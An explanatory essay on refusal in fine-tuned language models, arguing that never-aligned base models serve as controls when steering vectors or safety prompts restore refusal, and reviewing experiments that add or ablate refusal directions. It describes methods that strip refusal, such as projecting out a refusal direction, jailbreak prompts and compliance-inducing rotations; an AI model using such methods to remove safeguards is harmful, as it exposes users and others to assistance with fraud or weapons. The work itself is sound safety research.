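# Never-aligned base models as controls for refusal recovered by steering or safety prompts

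## What is in doubt when a fine-tuned model is made to refuse again?

Developers of chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or making explosives. Further training, even on harmless material, can leave a model complying with requests it used to refuse. Researchers can often make such a model refuse again without retraining it, either by adding a vector to its internal activations (steering) or by adding text to its input. Many of them take this recovery as a sign that the safety training was still present but hidden. To test that inference, researchers give the same treatment to a never-aligned control, a model that never had safety training, and see whether it refuses too.

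One example is Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open chat model from Google that was safety-trained before release and refuses harmful requests. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines a public version that other developers had trained further on finance material. This version complied with 21% of 100 general harmful requests and 71.8% of 142 harmful requests about finance. The researchers then computed a direction that marks refusal in the original Gemma's activations and wrote it into the finance version's weights, an edit they prove amounts to steering. Compliance fell to 0% on the general set and 7.0% on the finance set, without any further training.

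In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured compliance with harmful requests at every step of such a sequence, though they used added text instead of steering. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on about 10,000 extra safety examples, after which it complied with none of the harmful requests in their benchmark. Training it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers, raised compliance to 59.6%. Making its answers begin with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry" then lowered compliance to 2.1%. With only 256 extra safety examples, the three figures were 0%, 85.7% and 34.9%.

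### Two readings of the recovery

The first explanation, *retained safety*, is that fine-tuning left much of the effect of safety training in the weights, and the intervention only reactivated it. The second, *imposed refusal*, is that the intervention itself produced the refusals and would have done so in a model that had never had safety training. Both can be true, with each explaining part of the recovery.

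The literature leans towards retained safety, sometimes in its very choice of words. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) describes the safety mechanism of two reasoning models as masked by their reasoning. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) writes a refusal direction into "uncensored" models, which others had deliberately trained to ignore safety, and describes the result as "reinstating" refusal. Guo and colleagues are more explicit. A fixed phrase introduces no safety knowledge, they argue, so the recovery suggests that harmless fine-tuning "does not erase safety-relevant representations". (They also have evidence from inside the model, which raises questions of its own.) Spelled out, the argument from recovery seems to run like this:

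1. The fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests under the intervention.
2. The intervention brings in nothing that could produce those refusals.
3. So whatever produces them was already in the model.
4. So safety training put it there, and fine-tuning left it in place.

Only the first line is an observation. The second is open to doubt, more so for steering than for a two-word phrase. The direction that Chhabra and colleagues wrote into the finance model came from the original Gemma, whose safety training was intact. In a side experiment on a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, they compared a direction from the original model with one from the medical model. Under an attack that searches for a string of characters to defeat refusal, the medical model complied with 31% of requests. The original model's direction reduced this to 4%, while the medical model's own direction, at the same layer,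 reduced it only to 25%. Their explanation is that the original direction acts more selectively on harmful requests, which may well be right, but the more effective direction still came from outside the medical model.

Even where line 2 holds, the step from line 3 to line 4 is weaker than it looks. Before safety training, a language model learns from an enormous body of text that includes many people apologising and declining. If "I'm sorry" leads a model to go on declining, it may have learned that habit from this text. The recovery would look the same if the habit came from safety training, so we cannot identify the source from the recovery alone.

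### The stages of training and the word "base"

It is unclear at which stage of training the model acquired what the intervention draws on. First, *pretraining* teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large collection of text. The resulting *base model* continues text and has not been trained to answer or decline requests. *Instruction tuning* then trains it on requests paired with good answers, so that it behaves as an assistant. If those pairs contain no refusals of harmful requests, the model is still never-aligned, even if it is helpful. *Safety training* adds such refusals, or rewards them, and produces an *aligned model*. *Later fine-tuning* adapts the aligned model to finance, medicine, code or another purpose. If it refuses less afterwards, it is an *eroded model*.

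Developers seldom separate the middle two stages. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compares published checkpoints from each training stage of OLMo, an open model family. The base model showed little refusal, but the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining, refused nearly all the selected harmful prompts, as did every later checkpoint. An early checkpoint therefore can't be assumed to be never-aligned just because it hasn't yet had preference or reinforcement training.

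The papers also use "base" in different senses, which can mislead readers. In the strict sense, which a never-aligned control requires, it means the model after pretraining. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) uses it this way, comparing BASE and INSTRUCT versions of the same model. Chhabra and colleagues use "base model" for the aligned model from which fine-tuning starts, but in their results table BASE is the eroded model before repair. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) also use the term for the starting point of fine-tuning, and that model already refused some harmful prompts, since they selected their safety examples from those prompts. Guo and colleagues copy activations from one model into another and use "base" for whichever model receives them, first the eroded model and then the aligned one. A reader who sees that a steered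 "base model" refuses may therefore be reading about a model with all its safety training. "Aligned model" or "eroded model" would do for the uses in Chhabra and colleagues and in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado.

### How refusal steering works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called the token's *activation* at that layer. Steering changes these numbers while the model generates text.

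Most papers follow the method of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters.

1. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the activations at one layer and one token position.
2. Average the activations of each set. Call the harmful mean μ and the harmless mean ν.
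3. Subtract: r = μ − ν. This is the *refusal direction*, and the method goes by the name of difference-in-means.
4. Do the same for other layers and positions, and keep the r that performs best on fresh requests. Removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.
5. At the chosen layer, replace each activation h by h' = h + a r, where the number a sets the strength.

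Arditi and colleagues add r itself, so a = 1. Later work varies the strength, as in *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), where a positive strength steers towards refusal and a negative one towards compliance. Projecting r out of the activations, instead of adding it, weakens refusal.

Another difference is that Sheng and colleagues average separately over the requests the model refused and those it answered, regardless of whether they were harmful. This would be awkward to do with a base model, which refuses so rarely that the refused group would be almost empty.

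A small example in two dimensions shows what the addition does. Suppose two harmful requests give the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (1, 4). Then μ = (5, 2), ν = (1, 3) and r = (4, −1). Suppose further that the layers above turn an activation into a refusal whenever its first number exceeds 3.5. After fine-tuning, a harmful request produces only h = (2, 2), and the model complies. Steering with a = 0.5 gives

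h' = (2, 2) + 0.5 × (4, −1) = (4, 1.5),

and the model refuses. An average harmless request, at (1, 3), moves to (3, 2.5) and still gets its answer. With a = 1, however, it moves to (5, 2), which is exactly the harmful mean, and the model refuses that request as well.

Real models do this too. One model that Arditi and colleagues steered refused a harmless request about yoga. This is expected, because step 4 selects r partly for how well it makes a model refuse harmless requests, so there is reason to suspect that a vector chosen this way imposes refusal.

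In the example, steering made the first number large, but the rule that turns a large first number into a refusal was already in the later layers. Safety training may have put that rule there, or a base model may have a similar one from pretraining. If it does, the same steering would make the base model refuse too.

Chhabra and colleagues steer in a less blunt way, by editing a weight matrix W of the eroded model:

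W' = W + α r rᵀ Π W.

Here α is a fixed strength, and Π is a projection that keeps only the part of the layer's output which is most active on harmful requests. For an input x the old output is h = Wx, and the new one is

W'x = h + α (rᵀ Π h) r.

This is the steering formula with a = α (rᵀ Π h) in place of a constant, so the strength now depends on the request and should be close to zero for most harmless ones. On 1,000 harmless instructions, plain addition of a refusal vector raised the refusal rate of five fine-tuned models by an average of 94 percentage points, while the weight edit raised it by 0.2 points.

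The weight edit can only enlarge a component along r that the eroded model already produces, so it has no effect if rᵀ Π h is zero. This does not show that the refusal is recovered rather than imposed, because the component need not come from safety training. A base model may also represent harmful and harmless requests differently because they are about different things, and the edit would then have a component to enlarge in that model too.

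### Safety prompts, refusal openings and the two rates

A *safety prompt* is text in the model's input that tells it to refuse harmful requests or casts it as a careful assistant, for example "You are a responsible assistant and do not help with anything dangerous". A *refusal opening* is the first few words of the answer, such as "I'm sorry", which the experimenter writes and the model continues. Neither method directly changes the weights or activations. A refusal opening leaves the model less to do, because it only has to continue a refusal rather than produce one from the first word. The model can still fail to refuse, for example by continuing "I'm sorry" with "to hear that, here is how".

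The opening of an answer can also be used to measure refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports the probability that a model begins with a refusal on its own. In five models, fine-tuning on harmful data lowered this probability from a range of 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. This measure covers only how answers begin, so it does not establish whether a model refuses completely.

For complete answers the literature uses two rates. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that the model refuses. It needs separate reporting for harmful and for harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on the harmful set. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measure the second kind on harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, and call it the over-refusal rate. The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully:

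ASR = (harmful requests with a harmful answer) / (all harmful requests).

A second model usually judges what is harmful. The compliance figures above for Gemma and Llama are attack success rates.

Treating attack success rate (ASR) and refusal rate as complements, so that an ASR of 7% implies a refusal rate of 93%, does little harm with aligned models but can be badly misleading with base models. Asked how to pick a lock, a base model may continue with three more questions about locks, as though completing a list. It has neither refused nor helped. A judge that checks for harmful content will score this reply as safe, so a low ASR can be mistaken for refusal. A rule that checks for refusal phrases, which is how Chhabra and colleagues describe the scoring of their general set, will count the same reply as a successful attack. Arditi and colleagues score refusal and safety separately, and there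 is good reason to do the same when comparing an eroded model with a base model.

### The never-aligned control

The doubtful steps in the argument from recovery concern what the intervention would do without safety training, which can be tested. A *never-aligned control* is a model without safety training that receives the same intervention as the eroded model and answers the same requests. If it comes to refuse harmful requests about as often as the eroded model does, the recovery gives little reason to believe that any safety training survived. If it keeps complying, retained safety becomes more credible. A base model is the most readily available control. A *matched twin* is a closer control because it has had the same instruction tuning and later fine-tuning as the eroded model, and lacks only the safety data. Researchers have already used never-aligned models for other purposes. *Fine-tuning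 with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* trains models in which refusal "was never present", alongside models that have lost it. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) tests one safety intervention on three eroded specialist models and an unaligned base model, and reports large safety gains across its tests. That intervention blends a small aligned model's next-token predictions into those of the model under repair, so the added safety clearly comes from outside. The source of the refusal is much harder to identify when the intervention is a steering vector or a two-word apology.

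## What can a never-aligned control show?

Refusal recovery can be treated as a medical test, with recovery as a positive result for retained safety. How strongly a positive result supports that conclusion depends on how often the test is positive when there is nothing to find. Doctors measure this by testing healthy people, and never-aligned models serve the same purpose here. They have no alignment to retain, so every recovery among them is a false positive.

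### The false-positive rate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on this rate. The numbers below are invented, and the argument is new here, not taken from a refusal study. Suppose that retained safety is as likely as not before the test, and that 90% of models with retained safety recover under the intervention. Let f be the share of never-aligned models that recover too. Then

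P(retained, given recovery) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × f) = 0.9 / (0.9 + f).

The same recovery in the eroded model raises the probability of retained safety from 50% to only 53% if f is 80%, but to 90% if f is 10%.

Recovery multiplies the odds of retention by 0.9/f, which is 1.125 in the first case and 9 in the second. In the first case, a researcher who was 80% confident of retention before the experiment would become 82% confident, so her conclusion would rest almost entirely on what she already believed.

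Strictly, f should be the recovery rate among eroded models that have lost all their safety training. Nobody can identify such models without already having a reliable test for retention, so never-aligned models have to stand in for them. The 90% also needs checking, and it could be checked on an aligned model whose refusals the experimenter has suppressed with a jailbreak prompt (a text designed to get round them). The model's weights have not changed, so its safety training is still there, and a useful intervention should bring the refusals back.

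f is a share of models, not of requests. A control that refuses 80% of harmful requests under steering counts as one model that recovered, and it does not show that 80% of never-aligned models would. A refusal study with a single base model can show that false positives happen but little about how often, so estimating f takes many controls. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure epidemiologists use for this. They collect many comparisons in which the true effect should be zero and use the spread of the results as an *empirical null distribution* against which to judge the finding of interest. The study that introduced the method used 37 such comparisons in one application and 67 in another.

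Bots and colleagues also give two conditions for a valid negative control in its more common use, detecting a bias with a single control. The control must lack the causal link under study, and it must share the sources of bias that could produce the same result without that link. For refusal, this means the control must have had no safety training but must otherwise be as prone as the eroded model to refuse under the intervention. An ordinary base model comes much closer to the first condition than the second, which is why one would build a matched twin. Even in epidemiology, researchers seldom defend the second condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, only 4.3% of which explained why they assumed shared sources of bias.

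### Selective gain and excess recovery

The discussion so far has treated a model as either recovered or not, without considering how it responds to harmless requests. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses a model steered towards refusal as a teacher for another model, and this teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Some evaluations would miss such refusals. In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026) checked only that their steered models gave no unsafe answers to harmless requests, and they acknowledge that a model refusing every input would pass.

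A fairer score subtracts the harmless refusals. Write H for the refusal rate on harmful requests and N for the rate on harmless ones, with 0 for before the intervention and 1 for after. The *selective gain* of a model is

G = (H₁ − H₀) − (N₁ − N₀).

*Excess recovery* is the eroded model's selective gain minus the control's:

E = G(eroded) − G(control).

Neither is an established measure under these names. In the following invented example, the last row repeats the control with a single number changed.

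| Model | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests | Selective gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eroded model | 20% → 85% | 2% → 10% | 65 − 8 = 57 |
| Control | 30% → 80% | 3% → 35% | 50 − 32 = 18 |
| Control, altered | 30% → 80% | 3% → 8% | 50 − 5 = 45 |

Excess recovery is 39 points (57 − 18) with the original control and 12 points (57 − 45) with the altered one. The figures for harmful requests are identical in both versions, so testing only harmful requests would show a rise of 65 points against 50 either way and would not reveal the difference.

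Of the 39 points, 15 come from the eroded model's larger rise in refusals on harmful requests and 24 from its smaller rise on harmless ones. So in the original version, most of the excess reflects how indiscriminately the control refuses. The same vector makes the eroded model refuse harmful requests but leaves most other requests alone, so something in that model must distinguish the two. That might be retained safety or instruction tuning, since a model that has learned to treat text as a request may be better at sorting requests. The altered control sorts them nearly as well without any safety training, so safety training can explain much less of the excess.

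E therefore equals safety training's contribution in points only if the two models would have gained equally without any safety training and the contributions are additive.

Work on *probes* offers a precedent for subtracting what a test produces by itself. Probes are small classifiers trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A powerful probe can score well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave each word an arbitrary label, trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels, and subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. They called the difference *selectivity*. Probes on one layer of the language model ELMo identified parts of speech about as accurately as probes on a random representation, but with much higher selectivity.

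The closest precedent for excess recovery itself is a study of image generators. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made the generators "unlearn" a class, such as the digit 1 or male faces, and then tested whether the class was gone or merely suppressed. They trained each unlearned model on 20 examples of the class for 50 steps and measured how much of it came back. As a control, they gave the same training to a model that had never seen the class. For faces, the unlearned models regained 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as the control, and the researchers concluded that the forgotten data were still encoded. For digits, the unlearned models regained at most 0.32 times as much as the control. Each figure comes from one run, with 128 generated images per measurement, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the design is the right one for measuring excess recovery.

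Mandal and Gottwald divide by the control's change, whereas excess recovery subtracts it. A ratio becomes unstable when the control barely changes, which is the hoped-for result in a refusal study. Subtraction avoids this problem, but both measures are limited when a model already refuses often, because its refusal rate has little room to rise.

### The four outcomes

A researcher has to set a threshold for saying that a model "recovers", and Bots and colleagues advise deciding before the experiment what will count as a null result. If the threshold is a selective gain of 40 points, the eroded model in the example and the altered control both recover, but the original control does not. A change in harmless refusals alone therefore changes the study's outcome.

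**Only the eroded model recovers.** This outcome best supports retained safety. The intervention did not produce selective refusal in a model without safety training, so the eroded model probably contributed something. How strongly this points to safety training depends on how else the two models differ. A plain base model used as the control also lacks instruction tuning and the later fine-tuning, and either could account for the result.

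**If both models recover**, recovery is weak evidence for retention, though recovery beyond the control's may still be some evidence. If the eroded model gains 57 points and the control gains 45, the 12-point difference supports retention only if it exceeds what sampling error and the other differences between the models would produce.

**Neither model recovers.** Fine-tuning may have destroyed the safety training, or the intervention may have been too weak or applied at the wrong layer. Testing the intervention on the jailbroken aligned model described above can help distinguish these explanations. If it fails to restore refusal even in that model, it cannot detect retained safety, and the experiment provides no evidence about the eroded model. If it succeeds there, failure in the eroded model is evidence against retention. With the earlier numbers, the eroded model's failure to recover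 would lower the probability of retained safety from 50% to 10% if f is 10%, but only to 33% if f is 80%.

**Only the control recovers.** This looks paradoxical because the eroded model has had at least as much exposure to refusals. It counts against retained safety, but later fine-tuning may also have taught the eroded model to comply, which the control never learned to do. Some effects of safety training could then remain, masked by a stronger tendency to answer. The eroded model could also be damaged. In Mandal and Gottwald's digit experiments, the unlearned model that regained nothing was one whose unlearning method had already ruined its images. Its score of zero doesn't show successful forgetting, because a model that can no longer draw digits can't relearn the digit 1 in 50 steps.

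### Refusal learned in pretraining

The distinction between retained safety and imposed refusal leaves out a third possibility, that the model learned to refuse in pretraining. In that case, the intervention only made an existing tendency more likely to appear. This counts as imposed refusal by definition, but the word "imposed" wrongly suggests that the refusal came entirely from the intervention.

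Two papers offer some support for this reading. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that base models give far fewer harmful answers when their responses begin with a refusal. They regard continuing a refusal as a natural pattern of language that models should already learn in pretraining. *MLLMEraser* (2025) goes further and describes safety training as strengthening refusal tendencies that the base model already has, but its own evidence is a case study of one base model, Qwen2-VL-7B, which is thin support for a general claim.

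Pretraining can also instil safety by design. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds safety reflections to pretraining and tests the resulting base models before any fine-tuning. Their attack success rates on one benchmark were 2.92% and 1.01%, compared with 9.89% for a base model pretrained without the reflections. A low attack success rate does not establish refusal, but the difference between these models can only have arisen in pretraining, so a base model of this kind would make a poor never-aligned control.

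If the third reading is right, claims that safety was "hidden, not removed" are only half right. The intervention does bring out an ability that was in the eroded model's weights all along. But the model would have had that ability without any safety training, so its survival is not evidence of whether the effects of safety training survived. The ability and those effects may be hard to separate even in principle. If safety training mainly makes a model more likely to begin a refusal it could already continue, fine-tuning might remove that tendency completely and leave the older ability untouched. The eroded model would then respond to a refusal opening much as its base model does.

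A never-aligned control separates retained safety from the other two readings but not those two from each other, since the control refuses under both. Two further comparisons can help distinguish them. The first steers the base model with a random vector of the same length as the refusal direction. If this produces as much refusal, the model's response has little to do with any notion of harm. The second computes a refusal direction from the base model's own activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then tests whether steering with it also produces refusal. If it does, nothing from an aligned model was needed, which favours pretraining as the source.

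Work on probes ran into a similar difficulty. A probe's score on a control task, which uses arbitrary labels, can depend partly on what the language model represents, although it is meant to reflect only the probe. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the trained model with a random one, accuracy on the control task for parts of speech fell substantially. A never-aligned control's refusals likewise reflect both the intervention and what the model learned in pretraining, and excess recovery subtracts both. This is the right subtraction for a question about safety training, provided that later fine-tuning left the pretrained habit of refusing about equally strong in the eroded model.

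### Two fallacies

If the control refuses as readily as the eroded model, that only removes one piece of evidence that the safety training was retained. It does not show that fine-tuning removed the training. In the calculation above, if never-aligned models recover 90% of the time, the same as models with retained safety, the probability of retention after a recovery stays at 50%. It would fall below 50% only if never-aligned models recovered more often than models with retained safety.

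The jailbroken aligned model is a counterexample. Suppose steering restores its refusals, and the same steering makes a base model refuse. By the researcher's reasoning, the aligned model must have lost its safety training, yet nobody has changed its weights. Showing that one cause would have been enough to produce a behaviour does not show that another was absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, applies the same reasoning to probes, concluding that when selectivity is low, we cannot tell what the probe has used. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, make the general point for epidemiology, where the control result can be biased when the main result is not, and vice versa.

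If the control keeps complying, the eroded model's refusals still don't have to come from safety training, because the control may be unable to do what the intervention requires. Many base models follow instructions poorly, and a base model given a safety prompt may continue it with more text in the style of a system description. The eroded model has had instruction tuning and follows the prompt. The difference between the two models would then reflect their ability to follow instructions.

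This can undo an apparently strong result. Suppose only 10% of never-aligned models recover under a safety prompt, which would put the probability of retained safety at 90%. Suppose also that most of the others failed because they could not follow prompts, and that 80% of the never-aligned models that can follow prompts do recover. Nearly all eroded chat models follow prompts, so they should be compared with the never-aligned models that can too, and the probability drops back to 53%.

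A simple check is to give the control an equally demanding instruction unrelated to safety, such as declining every question about cooking. If the control doesn't follow that instruction either, its failure to refuse harmful requests is uninformative. If it declines the cooking questions but still answers the harmful ones, inability to follow such instructions is no longer a good explanation.

When steering fails to produce refusals, the cause may likewise be the method. Bunin and colleagues steered a base model, Falcon3-7B-Base, in two ways. A learned refusal vector lowered its share of unsafe answers only from 73% to 69%, but a rotation of its activations, trained to produce refusals, lowered it to 20%. Anyone who had tried only the vector could have concluded that the model has no refusal to bring out. The rotation does not prove that it has, because training the rotation may have supplied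 the refusals, but a control's failure to refuse is clearly a result about one model under one intervention.

A control's refusal rate can also fail to rise much because it is already close to 100%. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) removed refusal from five models by editing their weights and found that fine-tuning partly restored it. As a control, the researchers gave the unedited models the same fine-tuning, and average refusal rose only from 90% to 94%. They took this as confirmation that the fine-tuning had reversed the edit and does not produce high refusal in general. But four of the five unedited models already refused at least 96% of the time before fine-tuning. The fifth, SOLAR-10.7B, rose from 60% to 79%.

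## Does refusal steering make base models refuse?

Refusal steering often makes base models refuse, though the evidence comes from only a few models. In 2024, interpretability researchers steered three base models towards refusal. The models refused 48% of harmful requests on average without steering and more than 88% with it, close to the 90% that their chat versions refused unsteered. But the steered base models also began to refuse harmless requests. In later work, researchers added a refusal vector to another base model, and its behavior hardly changed.

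### Three base models and their chat versions

The group compared Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B with a chat version of each. The chat version of LLaMA 1 was Vicuna 7B, which other developers had built from it. The group used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute two refusal directions for each base model, one from its own activations and one from its chat version's. They added each direction to the base model's activations at every token, in the layer the direction came from, with a tunable strength.

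Base models need careful prompting because they haven't been trained on a chat format. Qwen's base model could handle the format used by its chat version. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until the group changed the label on the model's turn to "assistant". For LLaMA 1, the group used only plain user and assistant labels. They left out the description of a helpful, polite assistant that normally precedes Vicuna's conversations, because that text might prompt a base model to refuse. With the description included, another base model, Pythia 12B, refused every harmful request.

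They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and had the models always choose the most probable next token. An answer counted as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". They expected this rule to miss some refusals by base models, and they also read the answers themselves.

Even without steering, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and only 3% of harmless ones. The chat models refused 90% and 3%. These results count against the view that refusal is a product of safety training, since chat training in these models did not have to create refusal from nothing.

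Steering made the base models refuse whether the vector came from the chat model or from the base model itself, though the answers differed slightly. The result with the base model's own vector is important because that experiment uses nothing from an aligned model. In the earlier two-dimensional example of steering, it was unclear whether a base model has anything in its later layers that turns a large enough push into a refusal, but these base models evidently do.

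Both directions also induced refusals of harmless requests from Alpaca, so the selective gain on harmful requests is smaller than the full rise of roughly 40 points, and could be much smaller. The group wanted to know whether steering could induce refusal at all, for which harmless requests are the natural test, and did not look for the steering strength that best separates harmful from harmless requests.

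They also ran the reverse experiment, projecting the direction out of the activations at every layer and token. The three models then came apart:

| Base model | Without steering | With a refusal direction added | With the direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Refuses some harmful requests, often in the manner of a chat model | Refuses more requests, harmful and harmless | Almost stops refusing |
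| Gemma 2 9B | Refuses some harmful requests, often in the manner of a chat model | Refuses more requests, harmful and harmless | Almost stops refusing |
| LLaMA 1 7B | Refuses about half of harmful requests, briefly and bluntly | Refuses more requests, harmful and harmless, often by claiming incompetence | Refuses about as often as before |

In Qwen and Gemma, removing either the base model's direction or the chat model's direction had this effect. The group concluded that chat training had strengthened a mechanism these base models already had and used. If that is right, steering a descendant of either model whose safety training has eroded would act on a mechanism that existed before that training.

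### The LLaMA 1 exception

Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the model is unlikely to have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model can refuse without imitating ChatGPT, although imitation may well affect how the refusals are worded. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later, and their pretraining data may include ChatGPT's answers or other safety material.

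LLaMA 1 declined in a short sentence, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations. When steered with its own direction, LLaMA 1 often gave incompetent refusals, claiming that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. Perhaps this is to be expected from training on web text, where people say "sorry, I don't know how to do that" far more often than they object to a request on principle. A rule that looks for "I'm sorry" counts both kinds of refusal, so LLaMA 1's refusal rate under steering overstates how often it declined because of harm.

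Steering the same base model with Vicuna's refusal direction produced a different kind of refusal, so the wording of a steered refusal depends partly on the vector's source. If an eroded model gives fluent, principled refusals under a vector taken from its aligned ancestor, the fluency may come from the vector. Similar refusals under a vector computed from the eroded model's own activations would be stronger evidence that the fluency comes from the model itself.

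Removing the refusal direction gave the strongest sign that LLaMA 1 and Vicuna refuse by different means. Vicuna stopped refusing when the group removed its own direction, but not when they removed LLaMA 1's. LLaMA 1 kept refusing in both cases. The group suggests that chat training gave Vicuna new or different refusal mechanisms. They also offer a simpler explanation, that LLaMA 1 is a weaker model (it sometimes repeats the instruction instead of answering), and they can't tell from their data which is right.

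The group acknowledge that they tested only three models, that only one of these predates ChatGPT, and that they know little about the pretraining data of the other two. They also advise against reading much into the exact refusal rates, because small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably. They do maintain that base models refuse often, and more often when steered.

### Vectors that transfer in one direction

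The experiment closest to a replication is in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, which tested three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version and the instruct model. The researchers computed a direction for each version from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They added directions while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and removed them while the models answered 100 harmful ones. An answer again counted as a refusal if it opened with a refusal phrase.

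| Model under test | Source of the direction | Refusal of harmless requests, before → after adding | Refusal of harmful requests, before → after removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 1% → 59% | 21% → 17% |
| SFT | SFT | 1% → 100% | 99% → 79% |
| SFT | Base | 1% → 85% | 99% → 99% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 0% → 100% | 98% → 1% |
| Instruct | SFT | 0% → 98% | 98% → 36% |
| Instruct | Base | 0% → 8% | 98% → 95% |

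The base model's row agrees with the 2024 result. Adding a vector derived from Llama-3.1-8B's own activations, with no contribution from an aligned model, made it refuse 59% of requests that it had almost always accepted. The researchers did not add the vector to the model on harmful requests, so the experiment does not measure selective gain.

Removal barely affected the base model, as with LLaMA 1. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B in 2024, long after ChatGPT, so the date of the pretraining text is a less plausible explanation for LLaMA 1's behaviour. The comparison is imperfect because a model that refuses only 21% of harmful requests has little refusal to lose. Removal also had little effect on the SFT model, which refused nearly all harmful requests, so resistance to removal is not unique to base models.

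The other rows concern transfer between models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* concludes that the base model's direction generally fails to steer either the SFT or the instruct model, and reports the same conclusion for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. The results clearly support this for the instruct model. For the SFT model, they support it only when the direction is removed, because adding it made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests. "Limited" transfer is a fair description of the whole table, but the SFT result is a large exception.

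In the 2024 experiments, the chat model's refusal direction worked in the base model, whereas in Qwen and Gemma the base model's direction does not work well in the chat model. These findings are compatible, because a base model may refuse when steered in several rather different directions, while later training leaves the chat model dependent on a narrower range. They do not show that the two models compute refusal identically, although talk of a shared mechanism might suggest that. The failure in Qwen and Gemma also does not seem to reflect a general problem with transferring vectors. The same researchers found that a direction separating true from false statements worked almost equally well whether it came from the base model or the later version, with effects differing by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete flip.

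*Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse, starting from their base checkpoints and using three methods: imitation of good answers, imitation of answers with safety reasoning, and preference training. In all three models, every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. Because the study did its own training from the base checkpoints, this change is less likely to reflect the many other ways that published checkpoints may differ. Safety training can thus create a geometric difference from the base model, even where steering makes the base model refuse.

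### Falcon3-7B-Base, where a vector failed

Falcon3-7B-Base was harder to steer. Bunin and colleagues barely reduced its share of unsafe answers with a learned refusal vector, but cut it from 73% to 20% with a rotation. A second version of their rotation reached 29%, while two existing rotation methods did about as badly as the vector, at 69% and 67%. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers to 200 harmful requests. A second judging model ranked the methods in the same order, with 29% and 36% of answers unsafe for the two versions of the new rotation.

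The 73% unsafe rate is hard to interpret because, as Bunin and colleagues warn, much of the output is degenerate, meaning that it continues the text in some irrelevant way. For example, when asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, the model produced an unrelated Java file, which Llama Guard labeled unsafe. Of the unsteered model's 200 answers, 54 counted as safe, but a keyword count found only 10 refusals, so at least 44 of the safe answers were not refusals by that count. A fall in the unsafe rate could therefore mean more refusals, or only a change from one sort of irrelevant text to another.

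In the published example, the model did refuse under the new rotation. Given the same request for an exploit script, it apologized and stated a constructive purpose. But the researchers applied the keyword count only to unsteered models, so the share of refusals after steering is unknown, as is the effect on harmless requests. The rotated model still answered about 80% of a set of school science questions correctly, so it was not simply broken.

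The vector may have been too weak to make the model refuse, though it was strong enough to lower the model's score on 100 arithmetic problems from 60% to 38%. The new rotation also has far more capacity. It acts on 35 dimensions in each of 20 layers and has about 2.2 million trained parameters, compared with 3,072 for a vector in a single layer. This makes it more plausible that training the rotation supplied the refusals.

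What the refusals show about Falcon depends on how the rotation was made, and the paper gives two accounts of that. In describing the training objective, it says that a defence needs refusals as the target answers. In describing the experiments, it says that the defence reverses a rotation trained to make the model comply. If the training targets were refusals, the result is weak evidence about Falcon itself. The refusals would be much better evidence of something learned in pretraining if the researchers only reversed an attack, because then the training included no refusal text.

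### "Uncensored" models

Models with weak or missing safety behaviour provide a looser test. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and Yu, 2025) reports steering weakly aligned models towards safer behaviour with few additional refusals of harmless requests. Its method picks the direction by comparing activations, without looking for refusal phrases in the answers, so it would suit a base model that rarely produces them. But a weakly aligned model has had some safety training, so its improvement fits retained safety and imposed refusal equally well.

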